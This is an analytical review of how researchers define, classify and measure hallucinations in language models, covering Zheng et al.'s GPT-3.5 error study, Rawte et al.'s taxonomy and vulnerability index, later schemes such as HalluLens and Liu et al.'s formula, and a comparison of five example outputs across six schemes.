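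Their main example of a recall failure is also odd. The question was what event ended the period in which Chang Ucchin was born in Korea. GPT-3.5 first replied that it needed more information, which is an abstention (a response that declines to answer), not a false claim. The researchers then asked when Chang was born, and the model gave 26 March 1891. When they repeated the original question, its answer was that Chang was born under Japanese rule, which lasted from 1910 to 1945 and ended with the Second World War.

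Zheng and colleagues count the final answer as correct and treat the birth date as the recalled knowledge that made it possible. But 1891 is 19 years before Japanese rule began, so the birth date cannot have been the basis for the answer. The extra question evidently helped, perhaps just by establishing that Chang was a real person whom the model could talk about. A reminder might therefore help in ways other than retrieving the necessary fact.

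### Supplying evidence and hints

Even with these flaws, such experiments reveal more about causes than a count of errors does. Suppose GPT-3.5 gets the length of a canal wrong. The weights may hold no reliable figure, or they may hold the right figure and the model may have failed to produce it. Both can lead to the same sentence, so reading the output can't distinguish them, but changing the prompt may. A hint that doesn't contain the figure should be of little use if the figure is missing, but it may be all the model needs if the weights hold the figure.

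For the evidence columns in the table above, Zheng and colleagues made the simplest such change, adding the relevant facts while keeping the questions and the model the same. In the May version, the number of wrong answers fell from 79 to 15 and factual errors disappeared. Less predictably, comprehension errors fell from 16 to 3, even though the questions hadn't been reworded. The added sentences may have made clear what a question was about, or a lack of knowledge may have caused some of the apparent misreadings. Either way, a clearer question isn't always the only way to fix a comprehension error in this scheme. Inference errors were the most persistent, with 11 of 18 remaining.

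The researchers then ran larger tests on GPT-3.5 with different amounts of help. They used 1,000 HotpotQA questions in the May version and 500 in the later one. They also used 1,000 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google. A computer marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The BoolQ results are the same in both versions.

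| Added to the question | HotpotQA, May 2023 | HotpotQA, later version | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| The sentences with the key facts | 73.0 | 73.0 | 86.9 |
| Those sentences and others on the subject | 73.0 | 71.8 | not tested |
| The Wikipedia section containing them | 66.5 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| The whole Wikipedia page | 51.1 | not reported | not tested |
| Only the subject's name | 50.3 | 59.7 | 75.5 |
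| The name and an introduction to the subject | 58.3 | 64.6 | 78.9 |
| The name and random sentences about the subject | 45.0 | 55.0 | not tested |

The upper rows are the closest results in these studies to the comparison needed to test Bang and colleagues' explanation. Giving the model outside knowledge made it more accurate, and much more so when the researchers had picked out exactly the right sentences. A real search system has to find those sentences first. In the May test, the model scored 51.1% when given the whole Wikipedia page, about the same as when given only the subject's name. The page contained the answer, so GPT-3.5 failed because it had trouble finding or using the fact in a long text, not because it lacked access to it.

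Giving the model evidence can't show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it, because a sentence containing the answer would fix both problems. The hints in the bottom three rows are more informative because Zheng and colleagues checked that the added sentences did not contain the key facts. When a hint led to a correct answer, the missing fact therefore probably came from the model's parametric knowledge. Random sentences about the same subject did worse than the name alone, which suggests that an introduction did not help simply by making the prompt longer.

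The size of the benefit is much less certain. In the May version, adding the name raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 13.3 percentage points, and adding the name with an introduction raised it by 21.3. In the later version, the gains were 1.7 and 6.6 points. On 500 questions, 1.7 points is eight or nine answers, which could easily be chance. The gains shrank mostly because GPT-3.5's accuracy without help rose from 37% to 58% between versions, while its accuracy with the key sentences stayed at 73%. The introduction probably does help, since it also raised accuracy on BoolQ by almost eight points over 1,000 questions. But failed recall looks like a much bigger part of the problem in the May version than in the later one.

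To test reasoning, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 break HotpotQA questions into smaller ones. Accuracy was 37% without this step, 38% when the model did it silently and gave only the answer, and 42% when it first wrote out the smaller questions and then received them back along with the original. When the model was also given the key sentences, the three figures were 73%, 75% and 78%. Writing out the smaller questions therefore added about five points with or without the key sentences, while the key sentences alone added 36. For these questions and this model, missing or inaccessible knowledge was a bigger obstacle than reasoning.

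### Closed-book errors in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. One current measure is AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from many fields that models answer from parametric knowledge. Its main index ranges from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. When the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

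Scores rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one set of results from Artificial Analysis with an index of 44. In the more recent set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These two numbers imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and doesn't fully answer about 9%, mostly because it abstains. The questions differ from those in HotpotQA, so the 12% can't be compared with GPT-3.5's results to measure progress.

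Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. By the figures above, Claude Fable 5.2's rate would be somewhat over half, even though it has the best accuracy. The lowest rate in the earlier set of results was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still achieve such a rate by nearly always abstaining.

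Other testers try to remove abstention from the comparison. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models not to abstain on its version of *SimpleQA Verified*, another closed-book test, and withdrew the scores it had measured without that instruction. A model that would otherwise decline a question now has to guess, so its error rate on this test includes mistakes it might not make in ordinary use.

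## What did Rawte et al. add, and does their scheme hold up?

Rawte and colleagues, who posted their paper in October 2023, took a broader approach than Zheng and colleagues, who closely studied 79 wrong answers from one model. Crowd workers labelled 75,000 passages for them, sorting the hallucinated sentences by type, category and severity. Rawte and colleagues used these labels to compute a score for each model, the Hallucination Vulnerability Index, which they hoped would also serve as a rubric for AI policy. Each label is fairly easy to understand on its own, but the types are muddled and the formula for the index has a serious flaw.

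### True prompts and false prompts

The first label Rawte and colleagues give a hallucination is its orientation. It is a factual mirage if the prompt is factually correct and a silver lining if the prompt is false.

Both orientations come in an intrinsic and an extrinsic form. An intrinsic factual mirage is a broadly correct response with a faulty detail added, while an extrinsic one strays further from the facts. A silver lining, which responds to a false prompt, is intrinsic if the story is unconvincing and extrinsic if it is detailed and persuasive. The paper's examples of wrong numbers cover all four combinations.

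| Type | Prompt | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic factual mirage | A tweet about a New York wildlife pathologist who angered polluters | He died in 2019 at the age of 94 (in fact 2023, at 84) |
| Extrinsic factual mirage | A tweet about the real bear behind the film "Cocaine Bear" | The bear consumed over 75 pounds of cocaine (there is no evidence for this) |
| Intrinsic silver lining | The US has more oil rigs in operation than the rest of the world combined | This is untrue, as the US had 1,094 of the world's 4,932 rigs in early 2020 |
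| Extrinsic silver lining | Adjusted for inflation, Oregonians earn less than when John Kitzhaber was first elected governor | Incomes have fallen by $21,432 for women and $27,841 for men |

Rawte et al. use "intrinsic" differently from Ji and colleagues, for whom an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. If the prompt is treated as the source, a wrong age for the pathologist would be extrinsic in Ji and colleagues' sense, because the tweet doesn't give his age. The oil-rig answer does contradict its prompt, but only because the model rejects the false claim there. Ji and colleagues' definition would therefore count even an accurate correction as an intrinsic hallucination.

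Rawte and colleagues don't keep to their own meaning of "extrinsic" either. In the FAQ at the end of the paper, they explain that extrinsic hallucinations are riskier because nobody can verify them from the prompt, which is Ji and colleagues' definition again. Their examples of wrong acronyms are no clearer. One model expanded NRA, the National Rifle Association, as "National Remington Arms", and another expanded ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, as "American Christian Life University". Both are factual errors in response to a supposedly false prompt, but they classify the first as intrinsic and the second as extrinsic, perhaps because the ACLU story is more elaborate.

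Another problem is that the split between factual mirage and silver lining describes the prompt and not the model's behaviour. In the table's two silver lining examples, one model disputes the false claim and the other supports it with figures exact to the dollar. A user would want to know which response to expect, but the annotators had no label for the difference. They marked each sentence as intrinsic, extrinsic or free of hallucination, and the collection the prompt came from determined the orientation. Comparing true and false prompts is a sensible experiment, but it needs a record of whether the model accepted the false claim.

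The scheme also needs prompts that are clearly true or clearly false. The true ones were tweets from the *New York Times*, and the false ones came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact looked into the oil-rig claim after Representative David Cicilline made it in 2012. President Obama had made much the same claim that February, and PolitiFact rated his version half true, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Obama's Oil Slick*. Without a speaker or a date, the claim is hard to call either true or false. Rawte and colleagues correct the model's answer by stating that the US had 462 oil rigs in 2022, which doesn't refute a figure for 2020.

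### Six categories and three degrees

The second label names the kind of detail that is wrong. Some of the examples below come from *FACTOID*, a follow-up by the same group (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025).

| Wrong detail | Name in the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym | Acronym ambiguity | NRA as "National Remington Arms" |
| Number | Numeric nuisance | A man who died at 84 dies at 94 |
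| Invented person | Generated golem | Yevgeny Kondratyuk, a resident of a shelled area in Ukraine |
| Invented quotation | Virtual voice | A rescuer in Turkey tells the Associated Press about the joy of saving people |
| Place | Geographic erratum | An earthquake strikes near Elazig instead of in Hatay |
| Time | Time wrap | Barack Obama is president during the war in Ukraine |

These categories are much easier to apply than the orientations, but they overlap. Kondratyuk doesn't exist, and the model also quoted him as saying that the shelling was intense, so he could go under either of two headings. So could the rescuer, Hasan Cetin, who appears in *FACTOID* as an invented person. Annotators could choose only one category per sentence, with a seventh label for anything that fitted none of the six. Rawte and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a model that wrote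 that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, a decade after construction began, for the centenary of the "European Civil War". Construction began in 1887 and the centenary was of the French Revolution, so the sentence has at least two errors but is counted as one.

Some of the illustrations are also doubtful. In a passage about protests in Mexico, Rawte and colleagues treat "National Electoral Institute (INE)" as an acronym error and correct it to "Instituto Nacional Electoral", but the model had only translated the name into English. The Obama example is not clearly an error either, because the model's passage mentions the annexation of Crimea in 2014, when Obama was president and did rule out sending troops. The sentence is wrong only if it refers to the war that began with the full invasion in 2022.

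The third label is the degree of hallucination, which can be mild, moderate or alarming. Annotators chose it by how much of the sentence was hallucinated, from a minimal amount to all of it. The label doesn't measure harm, so a sentence about a medicine that is correct except for one digit in the dose would presumably count as mild.

Rawte and colleagues measured annotator agreement on a tenth of the labelled material. They used Fleiss's kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can also account for the order of severity from mild to alarming.

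| Label | Kappa, *New York Times* | Alpha, *New York Times* | Kappa, PolitiFact | Alpha, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Category | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Degree | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The annotators agreed closely on the category of hallucination but noticeably less on its degree, especially for the PolitiFact prompts. Rawte and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of what percentage of a sentence was hallucinated. All three annotators were graduate students, according to a footnote. The table therefore shows that trained students can apply the scheme consistently, but it doesn't measure how consistently the crowd workers who labelled the full dataset applied it.

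### The dataset and its totals

Each of the 15 models wrote 5,000 passages, half from *New York Times* tweets and half from PolitiFact claims. The models ranged from XLNet, with 340 million parameters, to GPT-4. The researchers first labelled 2,000 passages themselves, which helped them write the guidelines and gave them a test for crowd workers. They kept only workers who were over 90% accurate on this test. Four workers then labelled each sentence.

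*FACTOID* reports that the dataset has 492,000 sentences, about 129,000 (26%) of them hallucinated. The hallucinated count appears to be too high. In the statistics table of the 2023 preprint, the entries for intrinsic silver linings add up to 16,584, but the printed total is exactly twice that, 33,168, probably because someone counted the column twice. Without the extra 16,584, there would be about 112,000 hallucinated sentences, or 23%. The larger figure was still in use two years later.

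Invented quotations are the largest of the six categories. For four of the others, *FACTOID* lists the number of hallucinated sentences, apparently counting only responses to true prompts:

- 14,800 with an invented person
- 13,050 with a wrong place
- 7,275 with a wrong number
- 6,600 with a wrong time, although the text of the same paper gives 7,500

These proportions of each error depend on the prompts, which were news items and political claims. News reports contain many quotations, so a model imitating a news report has many chances to invent one. Prompts about chemistry or programming would give a different distribution.

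Some prompts also concerned events that the models could not have known about. One tweet described rescue work in Turkey after the earthquakes of February 2023. The model wrote about a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in the Aegean Sea that toppled buildings in Izmir and killed at least 109 people, which matches a real earthquake in October 2020. An annotator could label the place, the number or the time as wrong, but none of the six categories captures the underlying error, which is that the model described the wrong earthquake. It probably did so because the right one was too recent to be in its training data.

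### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

Rawte and colleagues wanted one number from 0 to 100 for each model, with a higher number for a greater tendency to hallucinate. They printed this formula:

$$\mathrm{HVI}_x=\frac{100}{2U}\left[\sum_{x=1}^{U}\bigl(N(x)-N(EFM)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(EFM)+\delta_1(x)\bigr)+\bigl(N(x)-N(ESL)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(ESL)+\delta_2(x)\bigr)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

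- $U$ is the total number of sentences.
- $N(x)$ is the number of hallucinations by model $x$.
- $N(EFM)$ and $N(ESL)$ are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings.
- $P(EFM)$ and $P(ESL)$ are most naturally the shares of sentences that contain each type.
- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are adjustments that depend on how the model ranks against the others.

The notation is inconsistent, because $x$ stands for a model on the left but runs over sentences in the sum. The simplest workable reading is to treat each $N$ as a total for the model and drop the sum. The adjustments start at zero.

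A hypothetical model writes 100 sentences, 40 of which contain hallucinations: 5 extrinsic factual mirages, 5 extrinsic silver linings and 30 intrinsic hallucinations. Each half of the formula is then $(40-5)\times(1-0.05)=33.25$, so the index is also 33.25. If a second model also has 40 hallucinations in 100 sentences, but 15 of each extrinsic type, each half is $(40-15)\times(1-0.15)=21.25$ and the index drops to 21.25. If all 40 were extrinsic, split evenly between the two types, the index would be 16.

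For a fixed total number of hallucinations, the score therefore falls as more of them are extrinsic. The same would be true if $P$ were the share of hallucinations instead of the share of sentences. Rawte and colleagues intended the reverse. They considered extrinsic hallucinations more harmful and intrinsic ones relatively minor, so they wanted to leave the intrinsic ones out of the index, but the printed formula subtracts the extrinsic ones and keeps the rest.

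More hallucination still tends to raise the score. If 10 of the first model's correct sentences became extrinsic factual mirages, its index would rise from 33.25 to 36.25, but if the same 10 became intrinsic hallucinations, it would rise to 42.75. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by making its minor errors worse. The researchers may have computed the published scores with a different formula from the one they printed, in which case the scores may be better than the formula suggests, but a reader can't tell.

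Another difficulty is that the adjustments make a model's final score depend on the other models in the comparison. The researchers first computed the index for all 15 models without adjustments, then recomputed it using the mean, the standard deviation and each model's rank. Adding a new model could therefore change every model's score, which is acceptable for a ranking but awkward for a regulatory standard.

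*FACTOID* replaced the index with a simpler one:

$$\mathrm{HVI}_{auto}=\frac{100}{U}\sum_{x=1}^{U}\bigl(\delta_{BN}H_{BN}+\delta_{TI}H_{TI}+\delta_{IF}H_{IF}+\delta_{P}H_{P}\bigr)$$

Each $H$ marks one kind of hallucination (numbers, times, invented people and places), and each $\delta$ is again an adjustment based on rank. Before adjustment, every $\delta$ is 1, so the index is roughly the percentage of sentences with a hallucination. Hallucinations now always add to the score, and the index no longer separates intrinsic from extrinsic ones. *FACTOID* justifies the change on the grounds that the original relied entirely on manual annotation. The 2023 paper had called the index "auto-computable" and presented this as its advantage over Stanford researchers' manual grading of AI companies.

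### Do larger models hallucinate more?

GPT-3 was the most vulnerable model in the 2023 ranking, followed by StableLM and GPT-2, and T5 was the least vulnerable. Rawte and colleagues concluded that larger models are prone to hallucination without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on people's ratings of answers. Elsewhere in the paper, they cautioned that size and hallucination need not be directly correlated and that they had not evaluated the effect of RLHF extensively.

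The caution was justified, because GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost the same size (175 and 176 billion parameters) and neither had RLHF, yet GPT-3 ranks worst of the 15 models and BLOOM fourth best. The second- and third-worst models, StableLM and GPT-2, have only 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The listed sizes are also unreliable. The 2023 paper lists GPT-4 at 170 trillion parameters and *FACTOID* lists it at 1.7 trillion, though OpenAI has never published a figure. The 2023 paper lists Alpaca at 7 billion and *FACTOID* lists it at 65 billion.

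The best evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination is that GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, ranks as much less vulnerable than GPT-3. But OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Five models without RLHF also rank as less vulnerable than GPT-4, which had it.

*FACTOID* repeats the claim about large models without RLHF, although its new ranking contradicts that claim more directly. The four most vulnerable models are Falcon, GPT-2, Dolly and StableLM, none of which has more than 12 billion parameters. OPT and BLOOM, the two largest without RLHF, are in the middle with scores of 53 and 52. GPT-4 scores 46 and the tiny XLNet 45. Hardly anyone would choose XLNet over GPT-4 as a source of facts, so a low score can't simply mean that a model is reliable.

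### What the categories are good for

A label such as "wrong number" or "invented quotation" still helps a person or program check a text, because it shows what to look up and different details need different checks. A search can often settle where an earthquake struck, but it is much harder to prove that nobody ever said a particular sentence.

Rawte and colleagues tried to use the categories to test which remedies worked for which errors. Their first method finds words that a model is very uncertain about and replaces them with another model's predictions. They reported that it mainly helped with acronyms and numbers. For example, GPT-4's index for acronym errors on true prompts fell from 80 to 69. GPT-3's scores by category didn't change, even though another table in the paper shows a drop of up to 10.66 in its hallucinations.

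The method also tends to remove information instead of correcting it. After treatment, the oil-rig answer included the phrase "a total of number wells in operation worldwide", which contains no wrong number only because the number is missing.

The second method searches Google and compares each sentence with the results. A classifier flags any sentence that the results contradict or don't settle, so that a person can rewrite it. It flagged 26% of sentences. The method appeared to work better on invented people, quotations, places and times. Rawte and colleagues assumed that a sentence rewritten by a person would be free of hallucination, so their figures measure how much the system flagged, not how well people corrected it.

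The group continued to use parts of the scheme. *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (2024) keeps the two orientations in its definitions but studies only factual mirages, with four categories. *Visual Hallucination* (2024) applies the approach to models that describe images, using eight categories, including geographic erratum and a new one for miscounted objects. *FACTOID* also uses four categories, under new names, and drops what it calls "a few rare categories". These included invented quotations, even though they were the largest category in 2023.

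Other researchers have mostly cited the scheme without adopting it. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions the index among other metrics, and *HACK* (2025) describes both this scheme and Ji and colleagues' as sorting hallucinations by the context given to the model. Newer work often sorts errors by the kind of detail that is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily get this approach from Rawte and colleagues. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, takes its categories for numbers, entities and times from a 2024 paper by Akbar and colleagues. It then divides them much more finely, down to errors such as a wrong year in a citation.

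## Do later definitions and taxonomies pick out the same errors?

Later definitions and taxonomies only partly agree on which errors count as hallucinations. Almost every scheme since 2023 covers a plainly false answer to a closed-book question, such as naming the wrong Nobel laureate. The schemes differ when an output matches the facts but not the source, or matches the training data but not current facts. Depending on the scheme, a true but unsupported addition to a summary can be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic hallucination or not a hallucination. Ji co-wrote two of the definitions that conflict on this case.

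### Factuality and faithfulness as headings

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues argued that general-purpose chatbots need a different scheme from Ji and colleagues', because chatbots' errors are mostly factual and users expect them to follow instructions. They made factuality and faithfulness the two main types of hallucination and divided them into five subtypes.

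| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers that it is Paris |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A summary places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, where the text has the Great Lakes region |
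| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | From 2x = 8, the model concludes that x = 3 |

The two factual subtypes, contradiction and fabrication, each split in two. A contradiction may involve the wrong entity, such as naming Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell, or a wrong relation between the right entities. "Edison invented the light bulb" is a relation error because he improved on earlier designs. A fabrication may be a claim that nobody can verify, like the one about the tiger, or an overclaim, such as the claim that people widely credit the Eiffel Tower with starting the green architecture movement.

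Faithfulness is much broader here than agreement with a source, as it also covers following the user's instructions and consistency within the output. The answer "Paris" is true and contradicts no document, but the model did the wrong task. Many researchers would not call that error a hallucination.

The types also overlap. If an article correctly reports that the FDA approved a vaccine and the summary says the FDA rejected it, the summary is both unfaithful and false, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between the labels. Contradiction and fabrication are equally hard to separate, since a claim about an animal that never existed can't be verified, but a zoologist would call it false.

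Huang and colleagues also changed the meaning of "extrinsic" when they summarised the older scheme. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that cannot be verified from the source "or external knowledge bases". The correct year that a model added to a summary of the London mayoral election is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, which considers only the source, but not under this one, because an encyclopedia confirms the year.

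### Conflicts with the input, the context and the facts

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025. It sorts hallucinations into three types. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, a context-conflicting one contradicts something the model wrote earlier, and a fact-conflicting one "misaligns with established world knowledge".

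Later papers define the middle type, context-conflicting hallucination, in different ways. *OnionEval* (2025), a test for smaller language models, follows Zhang and colleagues and uses the term for inconsistencies within the model's own output. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses it for output that contradicts information the user provided. If a user mentions being vegetarian and the chatbot later suggests a steak, the error is a context conflict under the second paper's definition but an input conflict under the original scheme.

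Huang and colleagues' "context inconsistency" also concerns the user's material, while they call a model's self-contradiction a "logical inconsistency". A researcher who pools results on "context" hallucinations from these papers would therefore mix output that conflicts with a supplied document and output that conflicts with the model's own earlier text.

The slippage has caused few problems so far, because both 2025 papers list the three types mainly to set two aside and study only fact-conflicting hallucinations. But a scheme based on conflict also has no obvious place for additions like the election year, which contradicts neither the facts nor the article.

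### Hallucination without reference to the truth

By 2025 Bang and Ji had concluded that both surveys mixed up hallucination and factuality. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests they built with colleagues at Meta, they define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. They treat factuality, meaning whether the output is true, as a separate question.

*HalluLens* gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, a user asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. The answer is wrong, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. In another example, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model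 answers "Paris", which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and Ji's practical reason for separating hallucination from factuality is that a single score for both would not show which one a developer had improved. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more than before. Giving it a search engine can make its answers more factual, because it can look up what it doesn't know.

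*HalluLens* keeps the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" but redefines them. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and this category includes content that the input merely fails to support. Ji and colleagues classified unsupported content as extrinsic in 2022. *HalluLens* presents its categories as aligned with theirs, although its treatment of unsupported content is nearly the reverse.

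A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so *HalluLens* relies on guesses about what it contains. Two of the benchmark's three new tests use questions and writing tasks based on Wikipedia, which most developers presumably train on. The third asks about things that don't exist, which no training data should describe. This is sensible, but the Wikipedia tests mark answers against an encyclopedia, just as a test of factuality would. On those tests, scores for hallucination and factuality differ only where Wikipedia has changed since the model was trained or is itself wrong.

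Training data also contain contradictory claims. *HalluLens* does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the data supports it, even if the statement is controversial. Under this definition, a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a web forum in its training data is not hallucinating. Huang and colleagues do count errors copied from the training data as hallucinations, and call them imitative falsehoods. They use Edison and the light bulb as an example here too. The same sentence is therefore a hallucination in their survey but would not be one in *HalluLens* if the misconception appeared in the training data.

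The *HalluLens* definition is better suited to studying why models go wrong, because copying a false sentence and inventing one are different processes. The difference matters little to a reader who has just learned something false about Edison.

### Truth relative to a stated world

Liu and colleagues, who first posted their proposal in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, tried to bring all these definitions under one formula. They noticed that each definition assumes some body of truth against which to check the output, usually without describing it. Their definition makes the evaluator describe it:

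$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

- $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $C(y)$ is the set of separate factual claims in the output.
- $W$ is the reference world model, which might be an article, a database, a web page or the rules and position of a chess game.
- $P$ is the conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two disagree.
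- $T_{W,P}$ marks each claim as true, false or unknown.

The evaluator also has to specify which part of $W$ the model could see. For a closed-book question it sees none.

In one example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The system retrieves a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from the film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in the country. If retrieved documents override everything else, the claim about the capital is false, so the output counts as a hallucination. Whether the population claim is true is unknown, and that claim alone would not make the output a hallucination.

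The formula extends to software agents. An agent that has to press "Submit" on a payment page whose button is labelled "Confirm Payment" may write that it is clicking the Submit button. This implies that a Submit button exists, but the page's code shows that it doesn't. An agent that read the page correctly and pressed "Cancel" would have made a different kind of mistake, because it would not have implied anything false about the page.

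Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean an inaccurate internal picture of the world. They exclude cases in which a model may be uncertain but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. However, their formula can't exclude these cases because it applies only to claims in the output. They accept elsewhere in the paper that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Their definition therefore identifies a kind of false output, and establishing its cause requires separate evidence.

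The claim to cover all earlier definitions is also too strong. Only false claims count as hallucinations, so an unsupported addition to a summary does not count if the article leaves open whether it is true. Most of the errors that Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked were extrinsic, meaning unsupported additions of this kind. An evaluator could count these as hallucinations by treating the article as a complete description of events, as Liu and colleagues do in their example about a company's earnings. Anything the article leaves out would then be false, but few news articles are that complete.

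### Five outputs under six schemes

The disagreements are easier to see when the outputs stay the same and only the definition changes. The table uses these five:

- *Murakami*: with no document, a model wrongly names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.
- *Paris*: a document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked what the document says, the model answers "Paris".
- *2016*: a summary of an article about the London mayoral election adds the correct year, which the article doesn't give.
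- *Tokyo*: a model trained before the Paris Games answers in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo.
- *Storyhouse*: asked about a Hong Kong bookshop of that name, which doesn't exist, the model praises its collection of novels.

Some of the labels come from the papers' own examples, and the rest follow from applying their definitions.

| Scheme | Murakami | Paris | 2016 | Tokyo | Storyhouse |
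|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic if world knowledge is the source, otherwise extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if world knowledge is the source, otherwise extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues, 2023 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Context inconsistency | Unclear, perhaps context inconsistency | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication |
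| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Unclear, probably none | Fact-conflicting | Fact-conflicting |
| *HalluLens* | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination if the document is the reference | Not a hallucination, unless the article counts as complete | Hallucination if the reference is up to date | Hallucination if the reference rules out the shop |

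Every scheme counts the Murakami answer as an error, so the choice of scheme hardly matters there to a developer who only wants to know whether a chatbot gets facts wrong. The schemes also agree about "Paris", but only because the user asked what the document says. If the user had asked where the Games took place, a reasonable evaluator could let real-world facts override the document and accept "Paris" as correct.

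The definitions and taxonomies disagree most about the added year. Huang and colleagues come closest to settling the question with an example in which a model summarises news about a "Dr. Kim" and adds that the scientist is from South Korea. They attribute this error to a bias about names, but don't consider whether the addition would still be an error if Dr. Kim really were South Korean.

How the Tokyo answer is classified has the largest practical consequences. Suppose a developer connects a chatbot to a search engine and it stops giving outdated answers. A test built on Huang and colleagues' scheme would record fewer hallucinations, but one that strictly followed the *HalluLens* definition would record no change, because that definition doesn't count outdated answers as hallucinations.

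### Contradiction, support and severity

Part of the trouble is logical. Kees van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in data-to-text generation, and recast the classifications in terms of logical consequence. If $D$ is the data and $T$ the text, the two basic relations are these:

$$D \models T \quad\text{(everything in the text follows from the data)}$$
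$$T \models D \quad\text{(everything in the data follows from the text)}$$

A text that fails the upper test contains something unsupported, and one that fails the lower test leaves something out.

If support means entailment, contradiction is a special case of missing support, because consistent data that contradict a text can't also entail it. *HalluLens* defines an intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the input or lacks support in it, so the mention of contradiction is redundant. Ji and colleagues avoid this overlap by restricting "extrinsic" to unsupported content that the source doesn't contradict. A summary can still contain both kinds, so their labels work for single claims but not for whole texts.

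A test based on consequence also has to specify what background knowledge it allows. If a table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for a basketball team, it follows that the team has played 23 games only if we also know that basketball games can't end in a draw. The sentence about 23 games is therefore a hallucination if the test allows no background knowledge, but if the test allows unlimited background knowledge, "2016" is no longer a hallucination.

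Contradictory sources cause a different problem. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a web-sized collection of training data would support any sentence. *HalluLens* avoids this by testing whether some part of the data supports the statement, but both sides of many factual disputes then pass the test.

None of the six schemes has a category for misleading omissions. A match report that mentions the 18 wins and leaves out the losses contains no hallucination, because it follows from the table, but it could mislead a reader more than a wrong shirt number would.

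A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much harm an error can do. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a program that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. Falsely writing that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but falsely writing that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't. The two errors would get the same label under all the definitions above, and the same grade under Rawte and colleagues' scheme, which grades errors by how much of a sentence is wrong.

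### What researchers mean in practice

Researchers who write taxonomies think about definitions more than most, so their disagreements might not reflect how others use the term "hallucination". Two audits suggest that ordinary usage is even less consistent.

In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) searched the main archive of language-processing research for papers on hallucination published up to April 2024. They found 164 papers and kept 103, of which only 44 defined hallucination and 29 followed an existing framework. The definitions combined attributes such as "confident", "unfaithful" and "non-factual" in 31 different ways.

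The audit found that most of the papers, 87, still tried to measure hallucination. Only 44 defined it, so at least 43 measured it without a definition.

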